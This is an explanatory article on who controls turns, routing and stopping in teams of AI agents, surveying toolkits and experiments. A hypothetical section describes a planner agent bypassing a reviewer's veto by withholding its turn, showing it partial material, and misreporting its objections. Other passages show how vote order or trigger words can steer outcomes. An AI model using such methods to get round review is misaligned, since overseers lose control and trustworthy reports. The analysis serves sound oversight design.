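# Who directs the work in teams of AI agents: turn-taking and routing as a source of authority

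## What does it mean to hold authority in a team of AI agents?

A language model is a program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to continue whatever text it receives. Developers now routinely add software that lets the model take actions, such as searching the web, editing files, running other programs, or making payments. A model equipped this way is an AI agent. When a job is too long or too varied for one agent, developers often divide it among several, each with its own instructions, and let them exchange messages.

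A team of AI agents needs a way to decide which agent works next, what information that agent gets about the job, and when the work is finished. Sometimes a developer decides all of this in advance, but often another agent decides as the work goes along. Whoever makes these decisions has a large influence on the outcome, though that influence does not always amount to authority.

### What an agent is, and why it waits

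Anthropic's engineering post *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (an LLM is a large language model). A program assembles a piece of text and runs the model on it. The model writes a reply, which may include a request to use a tool, an outside function such as a web search or a file editor. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the message history (the running record of what the agent has received, written and done) and runs the model again. An agent takes a turn each time the program runs it and lets it write a message or use a tool. Saying that an agent "decides" something is shorthand for saying that its model wrote out a choice and the program acted on it.

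A language model does nothing between runs. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls bare language models "stateless response generators", meaning that they keep no memory from one run to the next and cannot perceive or change anything unless other software makes the connection. Apart from general knowledge from training, the only information a model has about the task in a given run is its context. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines context as the set of tokens (words or pieces of words) that goes into the model when it produces a reply, including the standing instructions, tool descriptions, outside data and message history. A person or program has to choose what goes into the context before each run.

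In a common arrangement, one agent or program, the orchestrator, assigns work to the others, the workers. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe it as a hub with spokes: the orchestrator breaks the job into pieces, hands them out, collects the results and tracks progress. *InconLens* (2026) lists such centralised designs among the most widely used in practice. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) calls the workers in them "non-proactive", and they run only when the orchestrator assigns them something. Unlike an employee left out of a meeting, a worker agent that isn't running cannot notice the omission and ask to join.

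Routing means deciding which agent receives a task or message, and so who takes the next turn. It need not require the orchestrator to use any judgement. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, distinguish the right to delegate from the routing rule, since a supervisor may either follow a fixed sequence or choose the next step based on what has happened so far. If the sequence is fixed, the orchestrator mostly carries out instructions, and the developer who wrote the sequence holds the power over turns.

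### Five powers that control of the turn can carry

"Control of the turn" consists of at least five powers. One orchestrator may hold them all, or a developer can split them up, for instance by fixing the order of work in code and letting a model word each task.

The most obvious form of authority is **choosing who acts**. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the main Claude agent decides for itself when to start workers and how many to start, partly by matching the task against a short description of each one. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* guide describes one command that queues a message for a worker without starting a turn, and another that assigns work and starts one. An idle worker can therefore have an urgent warning waiting and not act on it because no turn has started.

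Another part of authority is **wording the task**. In early versions of Anthropic's research system, the lead agent gave its workers short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker studied the 2021 car-chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's searches on 2025 supply chains. The lead had picked suitable workers, but its short instructions divided the work poorly. Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, point to a deeper reason why wording matters. In older multi-agent software, an instruction sent a task down and got a result back. With language models, the instruction also becomes part of the text from which the worker writes, so it affects the style and content of the answer as well as its subject.

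**Choosing what the agent sees** is easy to overlook because an agent's context doesn't show what was left out. A Claude worker ordinarily starts with a fresh context, and the main agent passes down only the prompt it writes for that worker. (The exception is a "fork", which copies the whole conversation so far.) If the prompt omits an error message or an earlier decision, the worker has to rediscover it or manage without it. Reid and colleagues note that workers generally cannot see the full task. That makes it hard for them to notice when a harmless-looking piece of work is part of a harmful or mistaken task.

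Another part of authority is **combining the results**. Anthropic says a worker may go through tens of thousands of tokens and send back a summary of one or two thousand. The main agent may then condense that summary again for the user. Krishnamaneni and Kurni use a small calculation to show how this step can change the answer even when every agent reports accurately. Nine workers vote yes or no in three groups of three, and each group has a lead who reports to the orchestrator. If two groups vote two to one for yes, the third votes unanimously for no, and each lead reports only the majority, the orchestrator answers yes even though only four of the nine workers voted that way. Reporting majorities reverses the overall verdict in 54 of the 512 possible patterns of votes, while reporting the number of yes votes never does. If each worker errs independently 20 percent of the time, reporting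 majorities raises the error rate of the final verdict from 1.96 to 3.02 percent. The 54 reversals follow from arithmetic alone, but the error rates are based on synthetic votes and don't predict how real agents would perform.

The last kind of authority is **stopping the work**. In Anthropic's research system, the lead agent reads the results so far and decides whether to look further. Agachan and colleagues ran a team in which a critic's approval ended the job at once, but the manager could also end it on its own. In 13 of 43 runs, the manager did so without the critic's approval and with rounds of revision still unused. The end of a run is therefore weak evidence that anyone checked the work. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) argues more generally that orchestrators in software pipelines establish that an agent followed the agreed procedure and declared itself finished, but not that its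 output is correct.

### Authority, influence and capability

An agent can hold some of these powers and still lack authority in the ordinary sense. Authority means having the right to give instructions that the other agents are supposed to follow. Influence means changing the result, with or without that right. Capability means having the tool needed to carry out an action.

The experiment by Agachan and colleagues comes close to separating authority from influence. Teams with the same five roles, tools and models wrote business reports about each of 43 laptops, once under each of two arrangements. In the flat arrangement, the manager passed work along a fixed sequence and could comment on it, under instructions that it had no authority to reject anything. In the hierarchical arrangement, the manager could send work back and require the worker to revise it, at most twice per run. The flat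 manager had influence, since a comment may well change what a worker writes, but only the hierarchical manager had authority.

The authority did not improve the reports. A panel of five models rated the flat teams' reports modestly higher for usefulness and clarity. The hierarchical teams' first drafts were indistinguishable from the flat teams' reports, so the paper attributes the difference to the revisions. The comparison is a little unclean, because the manager who could reject work also read the whole shared record, while the commenting manager saw only the latest piece. Nothing enforced the managers' orders, so whatever obedience they got came from the way language models respond to commanding text.

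An agent's authority can also differ from its capabilities. In OpenAI's system, every agent has the same tools, but the agent at the top is responsible for combining the findings and writing the final answer. Conversely, an orchestrator with no file editor can get a file changed by instructing a worker that has one. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, treat delivering a message, authorising an action and being able to trigger that action as three separate relations. Handing over a task also leaves open what else is transferred with it, which is why *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation to include the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability.

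In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) offer a way to test whether a participant's authority is real. They define authority as the power a system grants to perform operations or make binding decisions over protected resources, and they argue that a control changes authority only if it changes which combinations of participants can bring about an outcome. In their example, a bank's case handler with direct access to payments can compensate a client alone. If the bank requires a payment reviewer to approve, the same payment takes two participants. Hiring a second case handler with the same access would add no control, because either handler could still make the payment alone.

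### The reviewer who never gets a turn

A hypothetical team of four agents maintains an online shop. A planner is the orchestrator, and a researcher, a coder and a reviewer are its workers. The developer has written into the reviewer's instructions that no change may go live without the reviewer's approval. The shop's owner asks the team to add support for discount codes at the checkout.

The planner runs the researcher, which reports how the payment company handles discounts and mentions that a discount larger than the price produces a negative charge. The planner then runs the coder with the task "add a discount field, make the tests pass and publish", leaving out the remark about negative charges. The coder writes the change, gets the tests to pass, publishes and reports that it has finished. The planner writes a cheerful summary for the owner and ends the run.

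The reviewer's instructions gave it a veto, and nobody overruled it, but the software never ran the reviewer, so no model ever received those instructions. The planner may not have intended to bypass the reviewer and may have taken passing tests as good enough.

The planner used two of the five powers to make the reviewer's veto useless. It chose who acted and gave the reviewer no turn, then stopped the work, which ended the last chance to call the reviewer and have the change withdrawn. The planner's control over what the coder saw let the bug in but did not affect the veto. Suppose the publishing tool blocks any change without a recorded approval from the reviewer. The planner could still keep the discount codes from going live by withholding the reviewer's turn, but it could no longer publish them without the reviewer's approval.

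The test from Chen and colleagues leads to the same conclusion with numbers. For a given outcome, they look for groups that can bring it about but couldn't if any member left. A participant scores one divided by the size of the smallest such group it belongs to, or zero if it belongs to none. In the story, the only such group for "the change goes live" is the planner and the coder, who score one half each. The reviewer scores zero despite its formal veto. Once the publishing tool requires the reviewer's approval, the group becomes the planner, coder and reviewer, who score one third each.

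Even if the reviewer were guaranteed a turn, the planner could undermine its veto. The planner could ask it only to check the spelling on the new button, or show it the coder's summary instead of the code. Either way, the reviewer might sincerely approve, and the publishing tool would accept the approval. If the reviewer objected, the planner might tell the owner that it had "minor comments". A tool that requires a recorded approval would catch that last case, but it could not check what the reviewer had been asked or shown.

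In practice, developers do find that a main agent sometimes completes a task itself instead of delegating it to a worker, and Anthropic's documentation has a troubleshooting entry for this problem. Anthropic advises developers to ask for the worker by name, with a code reviewer as the example, or to describe more clearly when the main agent should use it. Either step makes the worker more likely to get a turn but doesn't guarantee one. In the same documentation, Anthropic notes that an instruction meant to curb excessive delegation "only steers Claude", and recommends hard limits on the number of workers and on spending, which the software enforces whatever the model decides. A veto that has to hold also needs software enforcement, and it needs to cover every route to the outcome. Chen and colleagues found a coding tool whose planning mode restricted direct file editing but left the agent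 a command line that could change the same files.

### Two claims about routing

In a centralised team, nearly everything passes through one agent, so engineers and researchers conclude that routing is a good place for oversight. Reid and colleagues describe the orchestrator as "a single point of control with broad oversight", and Qi and colleagues say that centralised designs make responsibility clear and the task's structure easier to enforce. *InconLens* adds that the orchestrator's messages compactly summarise the team's progress, so a person who wants to follow or interrupt the work knows where to look.

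The other claim is that routing is a single point of failure. Qi and colleagues also warn of overload and of dependence on one coordinator. Reid and colleagues also warn that an orchestrator that splits a task badly or picks the wrong worker damages all the work that follows, because the workers cannot see enough to correct the mistake.

Both arguments are based on the layout of the team, and only evidence about how agents behave can show how much weight each deserves. An orchestrator provides oversight only if it notices when a worker goes wrong and can block it. It is a single point of failure only if sound workers fail to rescue the job when the orchestrator is mistaken or hijacked. Both could be true of a team whose orchestrator catches the workers' errors but has nobody in a position to catch its own.

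## How do current systems decide which agent acts next?

Developers have at least eight ways of assigning turns in a team of agents. In some, ordinary program code picks the next agent, and in others a language model does. Agents can influence the choice even when code makes it, because the code often looks for a word that another agent has just written.

AutoGen, a Microsoft toolkit for building agent teams, is a convenient example because Microsoft published both the prompt its selector uses and the rules for handling a bad answer. However, Krishnamaneni and Kurni note that Microsoft has archived AutoGen and sends new projects to Microsoft Agent Framework, which Microsoft (2026) calls its successor. The new toolkit has five built-in patterns, in which agents work one after another, work in parallel, hand control to each other, talk in a group chat, or follow a manager. According to Microsoft's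 *Agent Framework's Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026), all five are now stable.

### Turns that the developer fixes in advance

The simplest rule is rotation. The developer lists the agents, and the program runs them repeatedly in that order, sending each message to the whole team. According to *autogen_agentchat.teams*, Microsoft's reference page for AutoGen's teams, a rotation with no stop condition runs indefinitely. A developer can set a maximum number of turns or choose a word that ends the run, such as "TERMINATE" in Microsoft's sample.

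Rotation would have helped the reviewer in the online shop, because each agent on the list gets a turn. But the reviewer could still miss its turn if a particular word stops the run. A coder that ended its report with "TERMINATE", for example, would stop the run before the rotation reached the reviewer.

A graph allows more varied routes. The developer specifies which agent may follow which, and the program checks the graph after every turn. In AutoGen's version, which Microsoft labels experimental, an agent can wait until all of its predecessors have finished or start as soon as one has. A connection can also depend on whether the last message contains a given piece of text. In Microsoft's sample, a writer, a reviewer and a translator work on a poem. If the reviewer's message contains "APPROVE", the translator goes next, and if it contains "REJECT", the writer tries again. AutoGen won't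 run a graph containing a loop with no exit, and the sample caps the conversation at 20 messages.

In this arrangement the developer fixes the possible routes and the reviewer picks one by writing a word. The program matches the word without checking what the reviewer meant, so a message such as "I can't APPROVE this, so REJECT" meets both conditions.

AG2, a separate project that grew out of AutoGen, can use a graph to limit which agents a model may pick as the next speaker. The example in AG2's *Customized GroupChat flows* is a counting game for three teams of three agents, where only team leaders can pass the turn to another team. After each message, the model is given only the agents that the graph allows to speak next. An agent can suggest one by writing "NEXT:" and a name, but the turn cannot go to an agent the graph excludes. This describes AG2 Classic, an older version that now receives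 only maintenance.

Krishnamaneni and Kurni use one graph for permitted handoffs and delegations and another for message delivery, so two agents may read each other's work even if neither ever acts right after the other.

### How a selector model makes one choice

A selector model reads the conversation and names the agent that should speak next. In Microsoft's *Selector Group Chat*, three AutoGen agents work out which Miami Heat basketball player scored the most points in the 2006–07 season, and by what percentage his rebounds changed between the following two seasons. A planner divides up the work, a searcher looks up figures (prewritten for this demonstration), and an analyst does the calculation. Once the searcher reports that Dwyane Wade led with 1,397 points, AutoGen has to pick the next agent.

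It first checks whether the developer has supplied a function for choosing speakers. If that function returns an agent's name, that agent goes next. If there is no function, or it returns nothing, the model chooses the next agent.

AutoGen then lists the candidates, by default leaving out the agent that has just spoken. If the developer supplies a second function to filter the list, the ban on repeat turns no longer applies and an empty list causes an error. The basketball sample switches the ban off, so all three agents are candidates. With the ban on, the searcher would have been left out just when it was needed to look up the rebounds.

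The system then fills in a prompt with the candidates' names, a short description of each, and the conversation so far, with the sender's name before every message. The default prompt opens with "You are in a role play game" and ends with an instruction to return only the next role. For the basketball team, Microsoft used a plainer prompt and added that the planner should assign tasks before the others start. Microsoft advises developers to keep the prompt simple for small models, and to consider writing a function once they are adding several conditions for each agent.

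The selector receives the agents' descriptions and what they have said so far, but not their standing instructions. It would therefore have no information about a veto in a reviewer's instructions unless the developer also mentioned the veto in the reviewer's description or in the selector's prompt.

AutoGen doesn't give the planner's assignments special status either. The planner had already written that the searcher should find the rebound figures, but this affects who acts next only because the selector reads it with the rest of the history. The planner words the tasks and the selector chooses who acts, so this design divides between two models powers that an orchestrator often combines. The history also includes whatever the workers have written or copied from outside sources, so text from a misleading document could reach the selector.

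The model's answer is text, so the software has to find an agent's name in it. AG2 Classic uses nearly the same default prompt, and AG2's *GroupChat* describes how the program reads the reply. If the reply mentions exactly one agent, that agent gets the turn. If it mentions several, the program sends a follow-up prompt with an order of preference: first the agent in whose voice the reply is written ("As the..."), then the one described as "next", then the first one named. The first preference suggests that selectors sometimes play one of the roles instead of choosing among them. If the reply names no agent, the program sends a similar reminder with the list of accepted names.

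If every attempt to choose the next agent fails, some agent still has to act. AG2 Classic allows two retries by default and then gives the turn to the next agent in the list. AutoGen allows three attempts and then goes back to the previous speaker, or to the first agent in the list if nobody has spoken yet. These agents get the turn because of their place in a list or conversation, without anyone having judged them suitable for the task.

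AutoGen's fallback also conflicts with its ban on repeat turns. The contributor extrasmall0 (2026) pointed out in *fix(agentchat): respect allow_repeated_speaker=False in selector fallback* that the fallback returns the agent that the ban has just removed from the list. If the selector fails again, the same agent speaks again. The contributor proposed picking at random from the remaining candidates, but the proposal was still open in late April 2026. Microsoft notes that the model may still name the previous speaker despite the ban, in which case AutoGen logs a warning.

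Nothing went wrong in the basketball run. The selector picked the searcher a second time, then the analyst, then the planner. AutoGen sent each reply to all the other agents and checked the stop conditions before choosing the next agent. The run would have ended after 25 messages, but the planner ended it sooner by writing "TERMINATE" under its summary. The selector could not have ended it, because it can only return a name.

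A demonstration with canned data can't show how well selectors choose. In related research on human conversation, Mori, Inoue and colleagues found that models could infer a plausible next speaker from the words alone (*Analysing Next Speaker Prediction in Multi-Party Conversation Using Multimodal Large Language Models*). But when the next speaker wasn't clear, the models named one participant too often, and giving them the rules of turn-taking reduced this bias. Predicting who will speak is different from deciding who should, so this finding is at most a reason to check whether a selector keeps favouring one agent.

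Agent Framework keeps the group chat but changes what the selector can be. In the star-shaped layout Microsoft describes, the central orchestrator can be either a function or a full agent with its own tools and instructions. After each turn, it sends the reply to all the other agents, so that each has the complete conversation before it acts. An orchestrator that is an agent can also decide that the work is finished, which AutoGen's selector could not do. In Microsoft's sample, the orchestrator is instructed to finish only after both participants have "contributed meaningfully", and the code ends the chat after four messages if the orchestrator hasn't already done so.

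### When code overrides the model

Microsoft ran the basketball example a second time with a short function that can override the selector. After a message from any other agent, the function gives the planner the next turn. After a message from the planner, it returns nothing and the selector chooses as before. The planner had two turns in the first run and four in the second, so it could read each result and word the next task before another worker started. Both runs gave the same answer, so the example shows a change in who controls the work but doesn't show that the work improved.

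A function can also fully determine which agent acts next. AG2's sample has a planner, an engineer that writes code, an executor that runs it, a scientist that reads papers, and a human administrator. The function always sends the planner's proposal to the administrator. If the administrator's reply contains "Approve", the engineer goes next. If the engineer's message contains Python code, the executor goes next, and if the code fails, the engineer gets another turn.

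In the printed run, the planner proposed that the scientist begin by looking for a paper. The human administrator typed "Approve", but the function gave the next turn to the engineer, because the code prescribes that after an approval. The planner's proposal had no effect on who acted next, even though the administrator had approved it. This did no harm here, because the engineer wrote a script that found a paper.

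Functions of this kind make the rule predictable, but the text that triggers it often comes from a model. One Microsoft sample for Agent Framework ends a group chat when the last message is from the reviewer and contains "approve", regardless of capitalization, so the reply "I cannot approve this yet" would also end the chat. In another sample, the researcher keeps the turn until it writes "I have finished", so the researcher effectively decides when the writer may start.

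A developer can avoid this problem by keeping the text of messages out of the rule. AG2's *SelectionContext* describes a filter that runs before a speaker is chosen and receives only the number of messages so far, the last speaker and the list of participants. In AG2's example, the filter keeps an expensive agent from taking the opening turn. The wording of messages can't influence such a filter, but the filter also can't respond to anything the agents have discovered. Other factors also affect whether replacing the model with code makes a team safer overall.

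### A manager that keeps a plan

A selector makes each choice from scratch. A manager in the style of Magentic-One, which Microsoft researchers described in 2024, also keeps a plan and a record of progress. AutoGen included a version of this manager, and Agent Framework has one called Magentic.

The manager reads the task, writes a plan, and assigns the first subtask to a worker. After each round, it fills in a structured progress ledger, where it also names the next speaker. If the team stops making progress, the manager can reset the work and write a new plan. In Microsoft's example, the team compares the energy used by three older AI models. The manager has a researcher gather the figures and a coder do the arithmetic, then puts together the final answer itself.

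The developer chooses the workers and sets the limits, which in the example are ten rounds, three rounds without progress, and two resets. Beyond that, Microsoft says, "everything between the goal and the answer is the manager's call." That covers all five powers described earlier, including deciding what counts as progress. If the manager mistakes stalled work for progress, it won't trigger the limit on stalled rounds, so only the limit on total rounds would stop it.

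AutoGen's version is stricter about bad choices than its selector. If the ledger lacks a required entry or names an invalid speaker, the software raises an error instead of giving the turn to another agent. A developer may well prefer an error if they worry about the wrong agent acting, but may not if they want the job finished overnight.

### Calling a worker or handing over to it

An orchestrator can also treat its workers as tools. It sends a coding agent a written request, much as it would call a web search, and receives the reply as the result. The worker usually sees only that request and does not choose which agent acts next, so the orchestrator stays in charge throughout.

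In a handoff, the current agent chooses the next agent and gives up control. Microsoft defines the pattern as agents transferring control to each other based on context, without an orchestrator. The next agent often receives the conversation so far, depending on the toolkit and its settings. It can then finish the job or hand it to any agent the developer has made available to it.

In the online shop, a tool call and a handoff would put different agents in charge of the reviewer's turn, though a diagram may show both as an arrow from the planner to the coder. If the planner calls the coder as a tool, the coder reports back to the planner, which can still call the reviewer before it answers the owner. If the planner hands over to the coder, the coder decides whether the reviewer gets a turn. Each handoff gives a new agent control over who acts next, so after several handoffs the person who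 started the job may never have heard of the agent in control.

### A root agent that creates its own workers

In the mechanisms described so far, the developer decides which agents exist. OpenAI now offers a service in which the model decides that too. Once the developer switches on one setting, the first agent, called the root, can create workers whenever it judges them useful, and those workers can create their own.

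The service gives the models six actions. They can create a worker, send a message, assign further work, wait for an update, interrupt another agent's turn, or list all the agents and what they are doing. Further work can go to any existing agent except the root. When an agent creates a worker, it writes the task and chooses how much of its own conversation to copy to the worker.

The developer has less control here than in the other systems. By default, at most three workers can be active at once, but there is no fixed limit on the total number of workers the agents create or the number of layers they form. The usual setting for limiting tool calls doesn't work with this feature. A developer can add instructions, such as a rule against creating workers unless the user asks for them. OpenAI also inserts its own instructions, which the developer can't edit or remove, telling the agents that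 they are all "equally intelligent and capable".

The output that the developer receives shows which agent created, messaged or interrupted which, but the text of messages between agents is encrypted. Developers do have one strong point of control, over the tools they wrote. When an agent calls one of these tools, the developer's own program has to run it and return the result, and that program could block the call.

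OpenAI has a second version of the service for longer sessions, with a default of six simultaneous workers. The main agent and its workers share one set of files, so a worker can learn things that weren't in its task. Workers also inherit the main agent's outside tools and the credentials for them, but they cannot use functions that the developer wrote. The live event stream sometimes omits messages between agents, though developers can look up each worker's history afterwards. OpenAI also warns that a completed "create" or "wait" action in the stream doesn't mean the worker has finished its task.

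In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the main agent also decides when to start workers, within any hard limits the developer sets.

### Agents that bid for the turn

Agents can also compete for the next turn. In Swarms, an open-source toolkit, every agent returns the message it would post and a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly it requests the turn. An agent can abstain by leaving the message empty. In a sample debate from LazyLLM, another toolkit, the agents bid from 1 to 10 and the highest bidder speaks next.

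*Think-Before-Speak* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a more elaborate version to simulate a town hall meeting, where six agents with different views discussed whether to make solar panels compulsory. Before each turn, every agent privately updated its opinion, rated how far the others contradicted it and how risky it felt to speak, and decided whether to ask to speak. It also estimated how many seconds it would need to respond. If several agents asked, the orchestrator, a set of rules with no model behind it, chose the one with the lowest estimate.

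Code therefore chose the next agent, but it did so by comparing numbers that the agents had written about themselves. An agent that wrote "two seconds" would beat one that wrote "five", however long either really took. Similarly, an eagerness score records what a model writes when asked how much it wants to speak, which may have little to do with whether it has anything useful to add.

Yang and colleagues compared bidding with a fixed rotation. Agents that felt contradicted were more likely to want to speak, and agents that sensed a hostile audience were less likely to. Once an agent wanted to speak, however, those feelings had little to do with whether it got a turn. The allocation rule mattered much more, with the odds of getting a turn about 3.3 times as high under bidding as under rotation. Part of that difference follows from the design, because a rotation ignores who wants to speak.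 The simulation also covered a single topic and relied mainly on one small model. But it recorded which agents wanted a turn as well as which ones got one, and a transcript alone would show only the latter.

The simulation also had two settings for when no agent applied. In one, the program picked an agent at random and made it speak, and in the other it let the silence continue. An engineering team would face the same choice, and silence could mean that the work is finished or that every agent expects another to act next.

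### The mechanisms side by side

The table's columns separate choosing the next agent from being able to influence that choice. The entries describe typical settings, many of which developers can change.

| Mechanism | Does code or a model choose? | Who can change the next actor? | What does the chosen agent see? | Who can stop the run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rotation | Code | The developer | The shared conversation | The developer's limits, or an agent that writes the stop word |
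| Selector model | A model, unless a function overrides it | The developer, and any agent through what it writes | The shared conversation | The developer's limits, an agent that writes the stop word, or an orchestrator that is itself an agent |
| Manager with a plan | A model | The manager, and workers through their reports | The team's messages, including the manager's assignment | The manager, or the limits on rounds and resets |
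| Handoff | A model: the current agent | The current agent, among successors the developer allows | Often the conversation so far | The current agent by finishing, or the developer's limits |
| Workers called as tools | A model: the orchestrator | The orchestrator | Usually only the orchestrator's request | The orchestrator, or the developer's limits |
| Fixed graph | Code, or a model choosing among allowed agents | The developer, and agents whose messages meet a condition | The shared conversation, unless the developer filters it | The end of the graph, or the developer's limits |
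| Root that creates workers | A model: the root or a worker with workers of its own | The root, and workers further down the tree | The task, any copied conversation, and sometimes shared files | The root by giving the final answer; agents can also interrupt a turn |
| Bidding | Code comparing the agents' bids | Every agent through its bid | The shared conversation and its own notes | The developer's limits |

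Toolkits rarely limit a developer to one row of the table. On 16 November 2026, Krishnamaneni and Kurni checked the official Python documentation for LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and OpenAI's Agents SDK. For each of four features, they recorded whether the documentation described it as a feature or a developer had to assemble it from other documented parts.

All four toolkits document a supervisor that directs other agents and routing that adapts during a run. In LangGraph and OpenAI's kit, the supervisor is a main agent that can call others as tools. In CrewAI, it is a manager for each crew of agents, and in AutoGen, it is the selector from the basketball example. Three of the four also document handoffs between equals, but CrewAI developers have to build these from events in the application.

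The documentation for the four toolkits doesn't describe a ready-made hierarchy in which workers report to leads and leads report to a supervisor. Developers can build one in each toolkit, for example by nesting one team inside another, but they must decide which decisions a lead can make alone and which it must refer to the supervisor. The audit covers only what the documentation describes and doesn't test how well the toolkits perform. It also leaves out Agent Framework, which Microsoft now recommends for new projects. Krishnamaneni and Kurni point out that even when a toolkit can choose a speaker or transfer control, the application must still decide when to accept the team's answer.

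## Does the order of speaking change what a group of agents decides?

Any method of assigning turns puts the agents in an order, and sometimes that order alone determines the outcome. The clearest example comes from voting theory and does not depend on language models.

### An order of votes that decides the result

Suppose three agents choose between options A, B and C. Agent 1 ranks them A-B-C, Agent 2 ranks them B-C-A, and Agent 3 ranks them C-A-B. Two agents prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. The orchestrator holds a vote between two options, then a vote between the winner and the remaining option.

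| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| C against A | C | C against B | B |
| A against B | A | A against C | C |

The option that the orchestrator holds back until the second vote always wins, so the orchestrator can choose the winner even when every agent votes honestly and the votes are counted correctly. Choosing the winner isn't much harder with more options. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (2015) shows that if voters are honest and their rankings are known, a computer can efficiently find a voting order that makes a chosen option win, whenever such an order exists.

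Agents that look ahead can prevent the orchestrator from getting the result it wants. If it wants A and saves it for last, Agent 2 can foresee that if B wins the first vote, A, its least favourite, will win the second. Agent 2 does better to vote for C in the first vote, and C then beats A. But the orchestrator can look ahead too, and against such agents it gets A by saving B for last.

When there are four or more options and the orchestrator must announce the whole order in advance, agents that look ahead when voting can prevent it from getting some of those options chosen. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, show that an agenda setter regains this power if it can choose each proposal after seeing the last vote, as an orchestrator usually can. Given enough rounds, the agenda setter gets its favourite option from any starting point, provided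 that for every other option there is an alternative that both the agenda setter and a majority prefer.

A free discussion between language models differs from the example, where the agents have fixed rankings and each vote removes an option for good. In a discussion, an agent can bring back an abandoned option or change its answer after reading a good argument. Many of the questions that developers give to agents also have a right answer, which makes circular preferences less likely. Without circular preferences, the orchestrator can't change the result by changing the order of the votes. If Agent 3 ranked the options C-B-A, B would beat both of the others and win in any order.

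Discussions also often end with a count of all the agents' final answers at once. The order of speaking can affect the result only by changing what the agents write before the count, and experiments are needed to measure how much it does.

### When the first speaker has more influence

In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) built teams from one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one. The agents spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, each reading everything written so far. The majority of their last answers became the team's answer. Every team answered 798 multiple-choice questions twice, once with the stronger agent speaking first and once with it speaking last. The experiment covered ten pairs of models, such as GPT-4o mini with Gemini 3 Flash.

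To measure influence, Xu and colleagues also had each model answer the questions alone. On around 45 percent of the questions, the two sides began with different answers and the debate ended with one of them. When the stronger agent spoke first, its answer prevailed in 79.8 percent of these cases, compared with 58.8 percent when it spoke last.

Accuracy changed much less, from 66.4 percent when the stronger agent spoke last to 68.8 percent when it spoke first. A 21-point shift on 45 percent of the questions changes the winning answer on about 9 percent of all questions. On some of those, the weaker agents will have been right, or both sides wrong. Teams in either order did better than the stronger model alone, which scored 62.3 percent.

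When the stronger agent spoke last, it had already read two messages from copies of the same model. Those copies may well have agreed with each other, so the stronger agent may have faced an apparent majority as well as an early answer, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Speaking last was less of a disadvantage when the stronger model had a bigger lead in ability. For each extra percentage point by which it outscored the weaker model when each worked alone, the gap in influence between the two orders shrank by about 0.4 points.

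Part of the disadvantage seems to come from how readily the stronger agent agrees. When Xu and colleagues instructed it to be less agreeable but still had it speak last, its influence rose by 9.6 points and the team's accuracy by 1.6 points. Instructing the weaker agents to be more agreeable as well increased the stronger agent's influence further, but the team lost about half of the gain in accuracy, apparently because the weaker agents' disagreement had been useful.

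Some models are much more prone than others to adopt an earlier answer. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash assign blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", selecting those that had divided its users most. The models had up to four rounds to agree on one of five verdicts. In one version they answered in parallel and saw each other's verdicts only after each round, and in the other they answered in sequence.

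Nearly 90 percent of the debates between Claude and GPT ended in agreement after one round when Claude spoke first, compared with only 40 percent when GPT did. In the parallel version, where neither model had seen the other's verdict, they agreed immediately on 66 percent of the disputes. GPT must therefore have adopted many of Claude's verdicts that it would not have reached alone. Claude, if anything, disagreed more often after reading GPT's verdict, though the parallel version also used somewhat different instructions.

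GPT seemed the most stubborn of the three models in the parallel version, revising its opening verdict in just 3.1 percent of its debates with Claude and 0.6 percent of those with Gemini. But it was easy to sway before it had committed to a verdict. Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model that separates GPT's tendency to repeat its own verdict from its tendency to follow others. If GPT had given a verdict in the previous round, the odds that it would give the same one again were 8.3 times as high. Each time another model gave a verdict earlier in the same round, the odds that GPT would choose it too rose 9.2-fold.

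The same-round figure was 5.2 for Gemini and 1.03 for Claude, so Claude hardly conformed within a round. In separate debates, reading a verdict roughly halved the odds that DeepSeek-V3.2 would give the same one, so it tended to move away from what it had just read.

The speaking order sometimes changed the verdict, although quick agreement alone doesn't show that it did. When judging on its own, GPT cleared the author of the post far more often than the other two models did. When all three debated with GPT first and Claude last, GPT steered over 70 percent of the disputes towards that verdict, but this effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

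To exploit the speaking order, an orchestrator would therefore need information about how its models respond to it. Letting a favoured agent speak first would work well on GPT-4.1 but hardly at all on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Sachdeva and van Nuenen describe all three models as outdated and warn that newer ones, which reason at length before answering, may behave differently.

### When later speakers do better

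In *AI Tour Meeting* (Kikuta, 2026), the advantage was reversed. Three agents, all running the model Qwen3.5-9B, planned a day trip. Each had its own personality, preferences and goals. On its turn, an agent could ask the others questions, propose an itinerary or declare itself satisfied, and the other two voted on each proposal.

Kikuta prepared 50 meetings in which the agents' preferences matched, 50 in which they partly conflicted, and 50 in which at least one agent had to give something up. Every meeting ran three times with the seats rotated, so that each agent spoke first, second and third. This rules out more popular tastes among the agents in one seat as an explanation for the results.

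When preferences matched, speaking position made no significant difference. In the other two groups, the second and third speakers got their proposals accepted significantly more often than the first speaker did. Kikuta suggests that later speakers can use what they have learned from earlier proposals and votes. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly, but supports it in one respect. Most of the first speaker's successful proposals came after it had asked the others what they wanted, while later speakers often succeeded without asking.

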